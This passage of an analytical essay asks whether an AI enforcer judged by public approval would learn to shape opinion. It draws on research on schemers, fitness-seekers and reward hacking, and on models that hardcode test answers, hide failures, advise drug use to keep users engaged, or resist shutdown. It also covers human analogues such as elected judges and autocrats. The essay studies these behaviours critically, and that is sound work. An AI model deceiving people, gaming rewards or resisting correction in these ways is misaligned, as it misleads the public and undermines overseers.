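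The other consideration counts against schemers. A schemer has to keep in mind that approval is only a means, and that it should stop seeking approval if something else would serve its plan better. If nothing else ever serves the plan better during training, this extra reasoning is useless and may disappear, leaving a system that wants approval for its own sake.

Fitness-seekers can also differ in how far ahead they look. If an enforcer trained myopically came to want its reward, it might want only the next survey score. The essay suggests that such a system would be less likely to seize power, because it probably couldn't do so in a single action. But it would still want a high score on the next survey, and the annex raises that score immediately.

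These types are idealised. According to the essay, real systems will probably have mixed motives, and it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will appear.

### Why rewarded systems may not want reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives reasons to expect training to produce something closer to a bundle of habits, or a goal other than reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He doubts that training will usually produce one, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. This means thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the system was already having them.

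He also answers the argument that selecting for reward must produce systems that want it, pointing out that such selection equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. In an enforcer's training, calm wording and high approval might go together so consistently that approval would be no more likely than calm wording to become the enforcer's goal.

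A capable system might resist becoming a reward optimizer. If it already cared about putting rubbish away, it could foresee that it would leave the rubbish on the floor if it came to care about reward instead.

This is a good reply to the claim that an enforcer would inevitably seek approval, but Redwood Research claims only that this is plausible. Unlike the robot, which can collect rubbish without thinking about the person who presses the reward button, an enforcer writing for the public has to consider how readers will react. On Turner's own account, training would strengthen those thoughts if they led to reward. El and Zou's second training method, which taught models to predict an audience's comments, might strengthen them quite directly.

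A language model is also trained on much text about ratings and elections before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has the concept of approval. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how such pretraining would affect his argument. But he considered varied training, and accepted that many different tasks could all strengthen reward-based thinking, while each task strengthened only its own narrow habits. He added that the same training would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

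Whether the enforcer would come to want approval may therefore depend largely on how varied its work is. If it only publishes a standard report after each raid, a few habits could earn nearly all the available approval. If it must also answer hostile interviewers and calm people during a plague scare, a few habits would not be enough, and a general tendency to seek approval would have a greater advantage.

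Evidence from current models suggests that the enforcer might come to want approval. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that these models routinely write the expected answers to tests directly into their programs and play down problems in their work. It judges this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. However, a kludge could behave the same way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up on the same classification, warns that people often fail to distinguish this kind of cheating from the motives behind it.

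### Patterns that survive by seeking influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers which patterns survive selection. Some patterns, such as organisms and corrupt bureaucrats, tend to expand their own influence, meaning their power over what happens, whether through persuasion or other means. He argues that if developers search among policies that understand the world well enough, any influence-seeking policy they come across will score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.

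One reason to expect many such policies, according to Christiano, is that a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is specific. This makes schemers more likely, despite the extra reasoning they need. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but doesn't claim to know how often. He describes a mechanism, as Elster demanded of such explanations, but gives no observed case.

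Once influence-seeking appears, attempts to remove it may only hide it. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Redwood Research illustrates this with an "honest test". Developers place a system in an isolated environment, tell it truthfully that it controls its own training there, and watch what it does. A system that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then refuse to use it. A system that wants to stay in use should behave well. Developers who discard every system that fails the test may be left with systems that want to stay in use, schemers, or systems that have learned not to believe the test.

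Renewal votes could have a similar effect on an enforcer. Training on ratings rewards high scores, whereas renewal votes select directly for enforcers that are good at staying in office. If votes shaped motives at all, they would probably favour wanting to stay in office over wanting approval. But there would be so few votes that most of this selection would have to happen among trial versions before the enforcer took office.

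*What failure looks like* also describes a failure very close to the enforcer's case that needs no influence-seeking. In its example, law enforcement is judged by complaints and by how safe people say they feel. At first, this makes people safer. Eventually, trial and error leads law enforcement to improve its scores by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. This requires only an easily measured target and a powerful search for ways to hit it.

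In a later scenario, an automated law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defending itself when people detect its bad behaviour and try to shut it down. Christiano sees no clear distinction between the two kinds of failure. The distinction would be especially hard to draw for Neyman's night watchman, whose creators would train it to resist unauthorised shutdown. If it resisted, observers might not know whether it was following its rules or trying to keep its position.

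### What models write about their reasons

One could ask a system why it acted as it did. Williams and colleagues tried this with a therapy chatbot from their experiments on user ratings, in which 10 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. They gave the trained model a scratchpad, a hidden space for writing out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not used in training. Its first explanations were vague, so the researchers told it to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation.

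They then showed the model two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model planned to warn him about relapsing. When the notes described him as too dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it planned to recommend a small dose and avoid mentioning the harm. It wrote that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful.

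The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. To make such a justification as hard as possible, the researchers wrote notes for another user saying that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. In one reply, the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. In another, it misread the notes and wrote that he would die *without* the drug. Only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it, and this was the only case in the analysis where writing out its reasoning led the model away from harmful advice. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered that it never was.

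Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can build elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. They suggest the model may have internalized the excuses it gives users and begun repeating them in its private reasoning.

Taken literally, the plan to keep a user coming back would be evidence of intent. In rare cases the model even wrote that it wanted power over the user. But earlier research found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reaches an answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Two other reasons for caution are that the instructions required a deep motive, which a model might invent to comply, and that the scratchpad changed the model's behaviour. In the booking task, the model stopped inventing successful bookings when it used the scratchpad, but it still concealed the error.

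An enforcer's explanations would be similarly hard to interpret. If asked why it put the hospital deaths in an annex, it might write that putting them first would cause panic and more deaths. This could be its real reason, an excuse for a habit that training had rewarded, or a lie.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also reports that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked.

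### Does manipulation require intent?

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether a habit could count. Carroll and colleagues review several in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Baron requires only that the manipulator intends some aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definition for language models. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user "toward an objective that is hidden from the user". An enforcer with only habits might have no objective to hide, unless an incentive from its training counts as one.

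Carroll and colleagues see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. A definition that ignores intent could count a system as manipulative for misleading someone once while trying out actions at random, which seems too broad. But including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Whether the enforcer intends readers to miss the annex can depend on how intent is defined. According to Ashton, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A superintelligent enforcer would surely foresee that many readers would miss an annex. If a higher score counts as a benefit, the enforcer would intend their ignorance by Ashton's definition, even if it used the annex purely from habit. Carroll and colleagues' definition requires reasoning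 or planning, so by that definition the same habit would not be intentional.

They want a concept of intent that separates accidents from deliberate, systematic patterns. A habit that selection has made common is neither, because it is systematic but unplanned. Covertness, in their sense, doesn't require a plan. It means only that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and even its designers may not understand what it is doing.

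Carroll and colleagues note that the law on market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in Britain. Something like the British rule would suit an enforcer better, since readers who believe that nobody died are equally misinformed whatever caused the annex. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety whether or not it has intent.

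### What depends on the answer

Motives matter most when circumstances change. The table gives plausible predictions for an enforcer that has learned to use annexes, assuming it believes what people tell it:

| Motive | Readers come to prefer blunt reports | Developers run an honest test | Nobody can remove it any longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps using annexes until retrained | Probably carries on as usual | Keeps using annexes |
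| Wants a high score | Moves deaths to the first page | Sets its score to the maximum | May take control of the survey |
| Wants to stay in office | Moves deaths to the first page | Behaves well | No longer needs approval |
| Has a further aim | Moves deaths to the first page | Behaves well | Pursues that aim |

A habit may stop working outside familiar conditions. If journalists began checking every annex, an enforcer that used annexes out of habit would keep using them and lose approval. One that wanted approval would look for another method, perhaps delaying bad news until after the vote. Redwood Research suspects that systems with only habits are less dangerous, since they have less ambition and depend more on their usual circumstances.

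Still, a model's habits can spread to situations it wasn't trained on. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained to nudge users into risky choices also lied consistently about failed bookings, which it had never trained on. Habits can also do a lot of harm in ordinary conditions, where an enforcer would write most of its reports.

A search for bad intentions would miss this harm. Investigators could read the enforcer's reasoning and examine its internal activity without finding a plan to mislead anyone, because there might not be one. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that observing ordinary behaviour is not enough to distinguish motives that lead to the same actions. It recommends studying models' internals and creating situations where the motives conflict, as the honest test does.

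Even a good test would show only what the enforcer was like when it was tested. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that it leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which may turn out to be the main influence. An enforcer that had just won a long mandate would have little more approval to gain in the near term, so any slight interest in the distant future might then matter more.

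Inspectors could detect the annex's effect without knowing the motive behind it. They would need to ask readers how many people died in the raid and compare the answers with the hospital's records.

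## Do human institutions that depend on approval shape opinion?

No public has yet judged an AI system on its whole record and decided whether to keep it, but human institutions have long faced that kind of judgement. Some judges must win a vote to stay on the bench, agencies need legislators to renew their budgets, and even dictators are safer if people think well of them. These institutions resemble the sycophantic chatbot on a larger scale. But the people who run them can anticipate a vote and plan for it, so their conduct is only limited evidence about how an enforcer without goals would behave.

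### Judges who face a vote

*Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) studied trial judges in Pennsylvania, at a time when trial judges in 39 American states stood for re-election. After winning a first election, a Pennsylvania judge faces a retention vote every ten years, a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. An AI enforcer's renewal vote might take much the same form.

Most voters know almost nothing about their judges' work. Huber and Gordon reasoned that a single notorious case could therefore decide a vote, and that it would nearly always be a case of leniency. If a prisoner commits another crime soon after release, newspapers report it and victims' groups complain. An excessive sentence attracts less notice, because almost every convict claims to have received one. By this reasoning, judges would become harsher as a vote approaches, even if they are already as harsh as local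 people want.

Huber and Gordon tested this on 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s, allowing for the state's recommended sentence and whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. Judges about to face a vote gave sentences about three to four months longer than judges who had just won one. That increase was 24 to 37 per cent of the median sentence, which was about 12 months. The researchers attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of extra prison time in total to the approach of retention votes.

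The lower total comes from comparing each judge only with the same judge at other points in the term, so it can't be the result of harsher judges happening to be closer to a vote. Prosecutors probably don't explain the pattern either, because they face election every four years, while judges in the same district face their ten-year votes at different times.

The judges pandered to voters in their sentencing, and the study gives no evidence that they changed what voters thought about crime. But Huber and Gordon cite a 1989 experiment in which the sentence people seemed to want depended on what they had read about the case. Almost all of those who read a newspaper account wanted a harsher sentence, while far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the original too lenient. An enforcer that adapted to public opinion could have a similar problem. If people heard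 about every dangerous laboratory it missed but seldom about the harmless ones it raided, it would win more approval by raiding too often.

Pennsylvania's judges rarely lose these votes, so the threat of removal can evidently change conduct even when voters seldom carry it out. But the threat works only if someone foresees the vote. For an AI enforcer, that might be the system itself or developers who revise it before the vote.

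Later research supports the finding in some places but not others. North Carolina requires its judges to rotate between districts, so researchers can compare their sentencing at home and away. In *Electoral Sentencing Cycles*, Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues found that felony sentences rose before an election only when judges faced an opponent and were sitting in the district that elected them. This is good evidence that the judges had voters in mind.

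Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, point out that all the earlier evidence came from four states. They found that the effect varied widely in strength across seven more states, apparently depending on whether sitting judges usually face challengers. The effect doesn't require a challenger, since Pennsylvania's retention votes never have one, but its size in Pennsylvania is a poor guide to its size in other electorates.

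### Agencies that win a reputation

Most agencies never face a public vote, but they need the support of legislators, who care about public opinion. This gives agencies a reason to try to influence both legislators and the public.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) studied how some American agencies came to make policy almost independently. He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else. He argues that agencies gain this autonomy when they have a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do, and supporters too varied for any one party to control.

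His first example is Gifford Pinchot, chief forester at the US Department of Agriculture, who wanted Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own department. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, denounced the plan and called Pinchot's bureau a fraud. Pinchot responded by publicising the bureau's achievements until much of the press believed the bureau knew more about forestry than anyone else. He also assembled a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Congress approved the transfer in 1905, and Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the law had not provided for.

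Gifford Pinchot's Forest Service sent out more than 9 million circulars a year. Congress has since restricted this kind of publicity by law. One politician complained that Congress usually found out what people wanted and legislated accordingly, but "Pinchot reverses the proceeding".

The campaign shaped opinion, but much of what it led people to believe was probably true. Carpenter finds that strong reputations rested on real ability. The Interior Department had more money to distribute than Pinchot did and had beneficiaries in every state, yet it never won comparable respect. Its Reclamation Service squandered its funds for developing dry land in the West, and Congress put its projects under outside review. However, Carpenter's evidence is historical and doesn't measure how many minds the circulars changed, and the complaints about Pinchot's hold over the public came from people he had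 just defeated.

An enforcer with a monopoly would start in the unique position that these agencies had to earn. If it also did its job well, public approval could weaken the check it was meant to provide, because politicians would hesitate to overrule a popular system they couldn't replace.

In the economist William Niskanen's model, agencies win support by misleading the legislature about costs. Officials want the largest possible budget, and they know what their work costs while the legislature does not. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency finds the largest amount of work it can do for slightly less than the legislature thinks the work is worth, then exaggerates the cost of doing any less.

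Suppose that $q$ inspections are worth $20q - q^2/2$ million dollars to a legislature and really cost $12q$ million. These are the figures for two possible programmes, in millions of dollars:

| Inspections | Value to the legislature | True cost | Cost the agency reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 96 | 130 |
| 16 | 192 | 192 | 192 |

The legislature would gain the most, 32 million, by buying eight inspections. But the agency reports that eight would cost 130 million, which makes them look like a waste of money. If the agency also exaggerates the cost of every other number below 16, the legislature will accept 16, or very slightly fewer so that it still seems to gain something. The agency has doubled its budget by changing what legislators believe, so this is also a form of opinion-shaping.

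The evidence for this model is weak. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, presented the first direct tests. If Niskanen was right, demand for public services should appear highly sensitive to their price, and demand for public employees should respond to wages only within limits. Existing research supported neither prediction. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, reports that most empirical tests since Niskanen's book have found that his theory has limited validity.

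The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls the theory's record mixed and explains that it is hard to test, because the result depends on what one assumes about the funder's oversight. Niskanen later allowed that officials might want income and perks instead of a bigger budget, or might believe in the agency's work. So private knowledge of costs lets an agency mislead its funder, but that doesn't mean it will. An enforcer with no wish for a larger budget might still come to exaggerate if developers kept adopting versions whose estimates happened to attract more money.

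### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

Some governments depend far more heavily on shaping opinion. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators stay in power mainly by convincing people that they govern well, whereas earlier ones relied more on terror. Its examples include Vladimir Putin in Russia, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru.

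*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models an autocratic ruler as either competent or incompetent. People are better off on average under a competent ruler, but only a small informed elite can observe competence directly. Everyone else infers it from their own living standards, the ruler's propaganda and what the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him.

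The ruler can try to prevent this by raising living standards. He can also pay for propaganda that blames hardship on outside causes, censor the elite's messages, buy the elite's silence, or equip the police to put down a revolt. Money spent on these other methods leaves less for raising living standards. An incompetent ruler may still survive by shaping opinion. Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier version of the model, shows that his reputation can improve even while living standards fall, provided that economic shocks are not too large. Censorship and buying off the elite can replace each other, and each makes propaganda more worthwhile.

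Real rulers have used all these methods. Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew won over important shareholders in newspaper companies, and the companies' boards then censored the papers for him.

Guriev and Treisman also compared speeches by five informational autocrats, seven old-style dictators and six democratic leaders. Words about economic performance made up 2.28 per cent of the informational autocrats' speeches, 0.99 per cent of the old-style dictators' and 1.87 per cent of the democrats'. Words about violence made up 0.51 per cent of the informational autocrats' speeches, 1.41 per cent of the old-style dictators' and 0.65 per cent of the democrats'. The sample was small and the researchers chose the leaders, but the pattern fits the idea that informational autocrats want to seem competent more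 than frightening.

Guriev and Treisman's best evidence that the public believes such rulers comes from the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used a completed higher education as a rough sign that someone belonged to the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and non-graduates gave similar answers about its freedom. Where it was less free, non-graduates were more likely than graduates to think it had a lot of freedom, by up to almost 8 percentage points.

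Approval of national leaders followed a similar pattern. In authoritarian states and flawed democracies, graduates were less likely than non-graduates to approve of their country's leaders, while in established democracies they were more likely to. General unhappiness doesn't explain the lower approval in authoritarian states, because graduates there were more satisfied with their own lives than non-graduates.

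These findings fit the theory but don't establish that propaganda caused the approval. Graduates might dislike autocrats because they care more about political rights, even if everyone had the same information. People in unfree countries may also hide their views from pollsters, and graduates might be less afraid to speak. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that polling in such places is difficult, but say most experts agree that Putin, Chávez and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had real public support for long periods.

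The people who knew what had happened in the laboratory raid would include the hospital's staff and anyone who had inspected the laboratory. The enforcer could win approval by checking power lines before its next raid. But its approval might also rise if it delayed the hospital's account of the deaths, or if it paid for a new hospital wing and the staff kept quiet in return. If nobody outside the enforcer knew what had happened, it would have no one to silence, and a reassuring report might be enough to win approval.

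### How far to move the public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for any policy it carries out. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and which one it wants depends on circumstances that may change. It can pay to change how many people support each policy, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones, so it has to decide how much change is worth paying for.

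Suppose that getting its preferred policy is worth $H$ to the elite, and that moving support from a share $p$ to a share $p'$ costs $k(p'-p)^2$. If no later period matters, the elite will pay to bring support up to one half only if the distance is less than

$$\Delta = \sqrt{H/k}$$

With $H = 1$ and $k = 25$, $\Delta$ is 0.2. If 35 per cent of people support the elite's policy, raising support to 50 per cent costs 25 × 0.15² ≈ 0.56, which is less than $H$, so the elite pays. If only 25 per cent support it, persuasion would cost about 1.56, so the elite accepts the majority's choice. The same elite therefore shapes opinion when support is close to a majority and panders when it is far below one. If AI made persuasion cheap enough to reduce $k$ to 4, $\Delta$ would be 0.5 and no majority would be too expensive to win over.

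An elite that looks ahead may change opinion even when it already has the policy it wants. Suppose that 40 per cent of people support policy 1, and that the elite wants policy 0 now but has an even chance of wanting policy 1 in the next and final period. If it does nothing now, it has an even chance of having to pay 0.25 for persuasion later, an expected cost of 0.125. Raising support to about 43 per cent now costs about 0.03 and reduces the expected later cost to about 0.06. An elite that gave no weight to the future would leave opinion alone in this case, though it would still pay for persuasion that immediately got it a policy it wanted.

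Over many periods, a single elite in this model tends to push society towards an even split, because an evenly divided public is the cheapest to swing either way. If power alternates between two elites with opposite aims, the one in power may prefer to move support to 30 or 70 per cent in the example, because overturning that majority would cost its rival as much as the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". In his simulations, when persuasion becomes cheap enough, neither elite can make its majority too costly for the other to overturn, and they again tend to push towards an even split.

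Kunievsky presents no data on real elites, and his prediction of a divided public may not apply to an enforcer. The elite in his model benefits from an even split because the policy it wants keeps changing. An enforcer facing renewal needs support for itself at every vote, so extra support would give it a margin of safety. The effect of easier persuasion is more likely to apply to an enforcer, because it makes more changes of opinion worth the effort, whatever their direction.

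### How often do agencies die?

Elected judges, Pinchot and informational autocrats could all foresee the value of approval. For selection to work without foresight, disapproval would have to remove institutions often enough to change what the surviving ones are like.

Many US federal agencies close, although many people assume that government agencies last forever. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) counted 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62 per cent, but those numbers work out at 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An older count by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. Lewis notes that Kaufman's count excluded every agency both founded and closed between 1923 and 1973, so it favoured durable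 ones.

Lewis's data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so agencies ended at a rate of about 3.8 per cent a year. To see how much selection that allows, suppose that one agency in ten has a habit of playing down its failures, and that the habit reduces an agency's yearly risk of termination from 4 to 2 per cent. Each year the odds that a surviving agency has the habit grow by a factor of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. Agencies with the habit would take about 107 years to become half of the survivors, compared with nine years in the earlier example of yearly reviews.

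The habit might not protect an agency even that much. Lewis finds that changes of political control are one of the main causes of termination. An agency's risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was founded. The risk was more than three times as high when full control of government had passed from one party to the other. Wars also raised it, because presidents reorganised agencies for the war effort. An agency that closes for these reasons hasn't necessarily lost public approval, so its closure does little to select for habits that win approval.

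Politicians do sometimes punish an agency for unwelcome information. Lewis mentions the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which annoyed members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices and angered southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community. It had also long faced opposition from the Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farming group. The Eisenhower administration abolished it. If decisions like this were common enough, they would favour agencies that withheld unwelcome information.

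Other studies suggest that what people know and feel about an agency can affect its survival. In the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, politicians end agencies only after learning about them, so the risk of being ended isn't highest when an agency is new. Data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 also show that this risk doesn't simply fall with age. If the same were true of an AI enforcer, its early reports might matter more than its later ones.

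*Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its active network of supporters. This explanation is tentative because it rests on just four cases, and supporters may value an agency even if it has done nothing to persuade them.

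The termination figures also overstate how much is removed. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but created a new board to take over its remaining functions. When it ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, most of the staff moved to the US Geological Survey. If habits of reporting move with the staff, closing an agency hardly selects against those habits. But people may also take a popular agency's habits with them when they leave for a new one, so a practice can spread faster than the agencies that began it.

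### Separating selection from foresight

Officials have goals and can plan, which is the main objection to using any of this as evidence about an enforcer without goals. In Price's equation, a habit can spread because those who have it survive more often or because the survivors change, and planning causes the second.

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 agencies put bad news in annexes. Over ten years, five of those 20 close, and so do 35 of the other 80. Of the 60 survivors, 15 use annexes, or 25 per cent. Meanwhile, officials at six of the other 45 survivors notice that annexes work and start using them, which raises the share to 35 per cent. Selection accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, and officials changing their practice for the other 10. Someone who saw only the first and last figures could not tell how much each contributed.

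Huber and Gordon compared each judge with the same judge at other times, so they measured only changes in individual judges' behavior. The judges became harsher while in office, so the removal of lenient judges can't explain the change. *Accountability and Coercion* is therefore strong evidence that people respond to the threat of losing office, but very little evidence that voters select among people with fixed habits.

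*Electoral Connection in Court* comes closer to isolating selection. It examined judges whose districts had changed politically and found that those in increasingly conservative districts did not alter their sentencing and won re-election less often. Voters apparently removed judges who failed to adapt. Such selection would change the bench without any judge changing, much as Alchian's unprofitable firms disappeared without anyone learning from the losses. But voters chose judges for conduct that suited them, so this is selection for pandering.

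Lim found that Kansas judges who faced partisan elections sentenced differently from those who faced referendums (summarised in Berdejo and Yuchtman, 2012). Lim attributed the difference partly to the judges' own preferences and partly to the effect of elections on their behaviour.

Guriev and Treisman conclude that the replacement of old leaders by new ones played an important part in the decline of violence by dictators. Of dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. But the new leaders may have deliberately chosen less violent methods because the world had changed. Selection would explain the decline only if violent rulers had lost power more often because of their violence. Lee Kuan Yew, however, seems to have changed by learning in office.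 He held more than 100 political prisoners early on, later relied on less violent methods, and advised other autocrats to do the same.

Better evidence would come from a practice that institutions had adopted for reasons unrelated to approval. Suppose new agencies copied the layout of their annual reports from the departments that founded them, and some of those layouts happened to put failures in an annex. Researchers could record each agency's layout in its first year and follow the agencies for several decades. If agencies with the annex layout lasted longer, seldom changed it, and passed it on to new agencies, the layout would have spread because the agencies using it survived.

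The researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for the difference in survival, such as a powerful department both favouring annexes and protecting its agencies from Congress. They could compare agencies from the same department before and after it changed its standard layout, and ask legislators and the public what they knew about each agency's failures. If agencies with annexes survived longer even when everyone knew about the failures, the annexes probably did not help them by changing what people believed.

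## How strong would the pressure be on a single enforcer?

Selection needs differences between candidates, and an enforcer with a monopoly has no rivals. If the public votes every five years on whether to keep it, there will be about 16 votes in a human lifetime. So few decisions about a single candidate seem unlikely to produce anything as intricate as skill in managing public opinion.

Biologists have had a similar argument about the Earth. The Gaia hypothesis holds that living things and their environment together form a system that keeps the planet habitable. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that evolution could not have produced such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that even a single thing can adapt if it varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new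 state lasts about as long as recent ones did. Arthur calls the last condition memory, because without it every change could wipe out earlier progress.

One of his illustrations is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spins every wheel once a second to get a particular phrase should expect to wait about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes. A billion locks spun at random would still need about $10^{16}$ years, because correct letters are lost with each new spin.

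A single enforcer could therefore become skilled at winning approval if some process made small changes to it and kept the ones that increased approval, but a renewal vote alone doesn't make such changes or select among them.

### Votes filter but do not refine

Arthur contrasts cumulative selection with a sieve whose meshes get finer towards the bottom. If someone pours in gravel, only the smallest stones come out, but no stone has become smaller. A vote that keeps or drops an enforcer works like the sieve.

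Suppose a single enforcer has the same chances of renewal as in the earlier example of yearly reviews, 90 per cent if it shapes opinion and 70 per cent if it doesn't. If there is a one in ten chance at the start that the enforcer shapes opinion, the probability that it does so is again about 52 per cent once it has been renewed nine times at five-year intervals. The public should by then be much more suspicious of its enforcer than it was 45 years earlier. But if the enforcer puts bad news in annexes, it hides the news no better than it did at the start.

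Replacing rejected enforcers also makes it more likely that a shaper is in office. Shapers last ten terms on average, and the others last three and a third. If each replacement again has a one in ten chance of shaping opinion, a shaper is in office about 25 per cent of the time in the long run, instead of 10 per cent. Further voting does not raise the figure above that level.

*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) models this limit with a die that stays as it lands for as many steps as the number it shows, and is then rolled again. With a six-sided die, the average roll is 3.5, but an observer who looks at a random moment will see 4.3 on average, because high numbers stay on show for longer. Later rolls are no higher on average than earlier ones. In another version, the die starts with one face and gains another each time it lands on its highest number. The average then keeps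 rising, to about 12 after 1,000 steps, because each roll builds on earlier successes.

Nine rounds of daily selection among versions could raise an enforcer's approval much more than nine renewals over 45 years, because the renewals would not improve its reporting instructions. Suppose that each day the developers write ten variants of these instructions, poll 1,000 people about each, keep the most popular and vary it again the next day. If the variants' true effects on approval have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the winner will be about 0.8 points better than the average variant, allowing for sampling error in the polls. If these gains add up, nine days of selection are worth about 7.5 points, and the final instructions may combine tricks that no version used on the first day. Some of the gain would probably come from clearer writing.

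### GPT-4o and its successors

Public approval has already kept one AI model in service. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and that August it removed the model itself when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it back. Some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

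OpenAI wrote in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

The episode shows a link between approval and retention, but it is weak evidence about an enforcer. The protest came from a subset of customers, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them. It does not establish that GPT-4o had changed what those customers believed or wanted, since they may just have enjoyed using it. Their support also did not keep the model available for long.

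The more important effect may have been on the models that followed. OpenAI says that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust how warm the replies were. A trait people liked thus influenced later models even though the original model went out of use. If an enforcer's developers did the same, each version would build on what had won approval before, which doesn't happen with a simple vote, and later versions could become better at winning approval.

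### Where technique could improve

Developers can now revise a model in use many times a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects the reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In one comparison, users kept the new model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

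Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it began asking users to clarify their requests instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. An enforcer trained in this way might learn to leave its riskiest operations out of the reports that people rate.

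Engineers at Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when users are real than when they are simulated, because real users are trying to get something done. This is a fair point about programmers, who soon find out when code doesn't work, but the public would have no comparable way to discover that a raid had been unnecessary.

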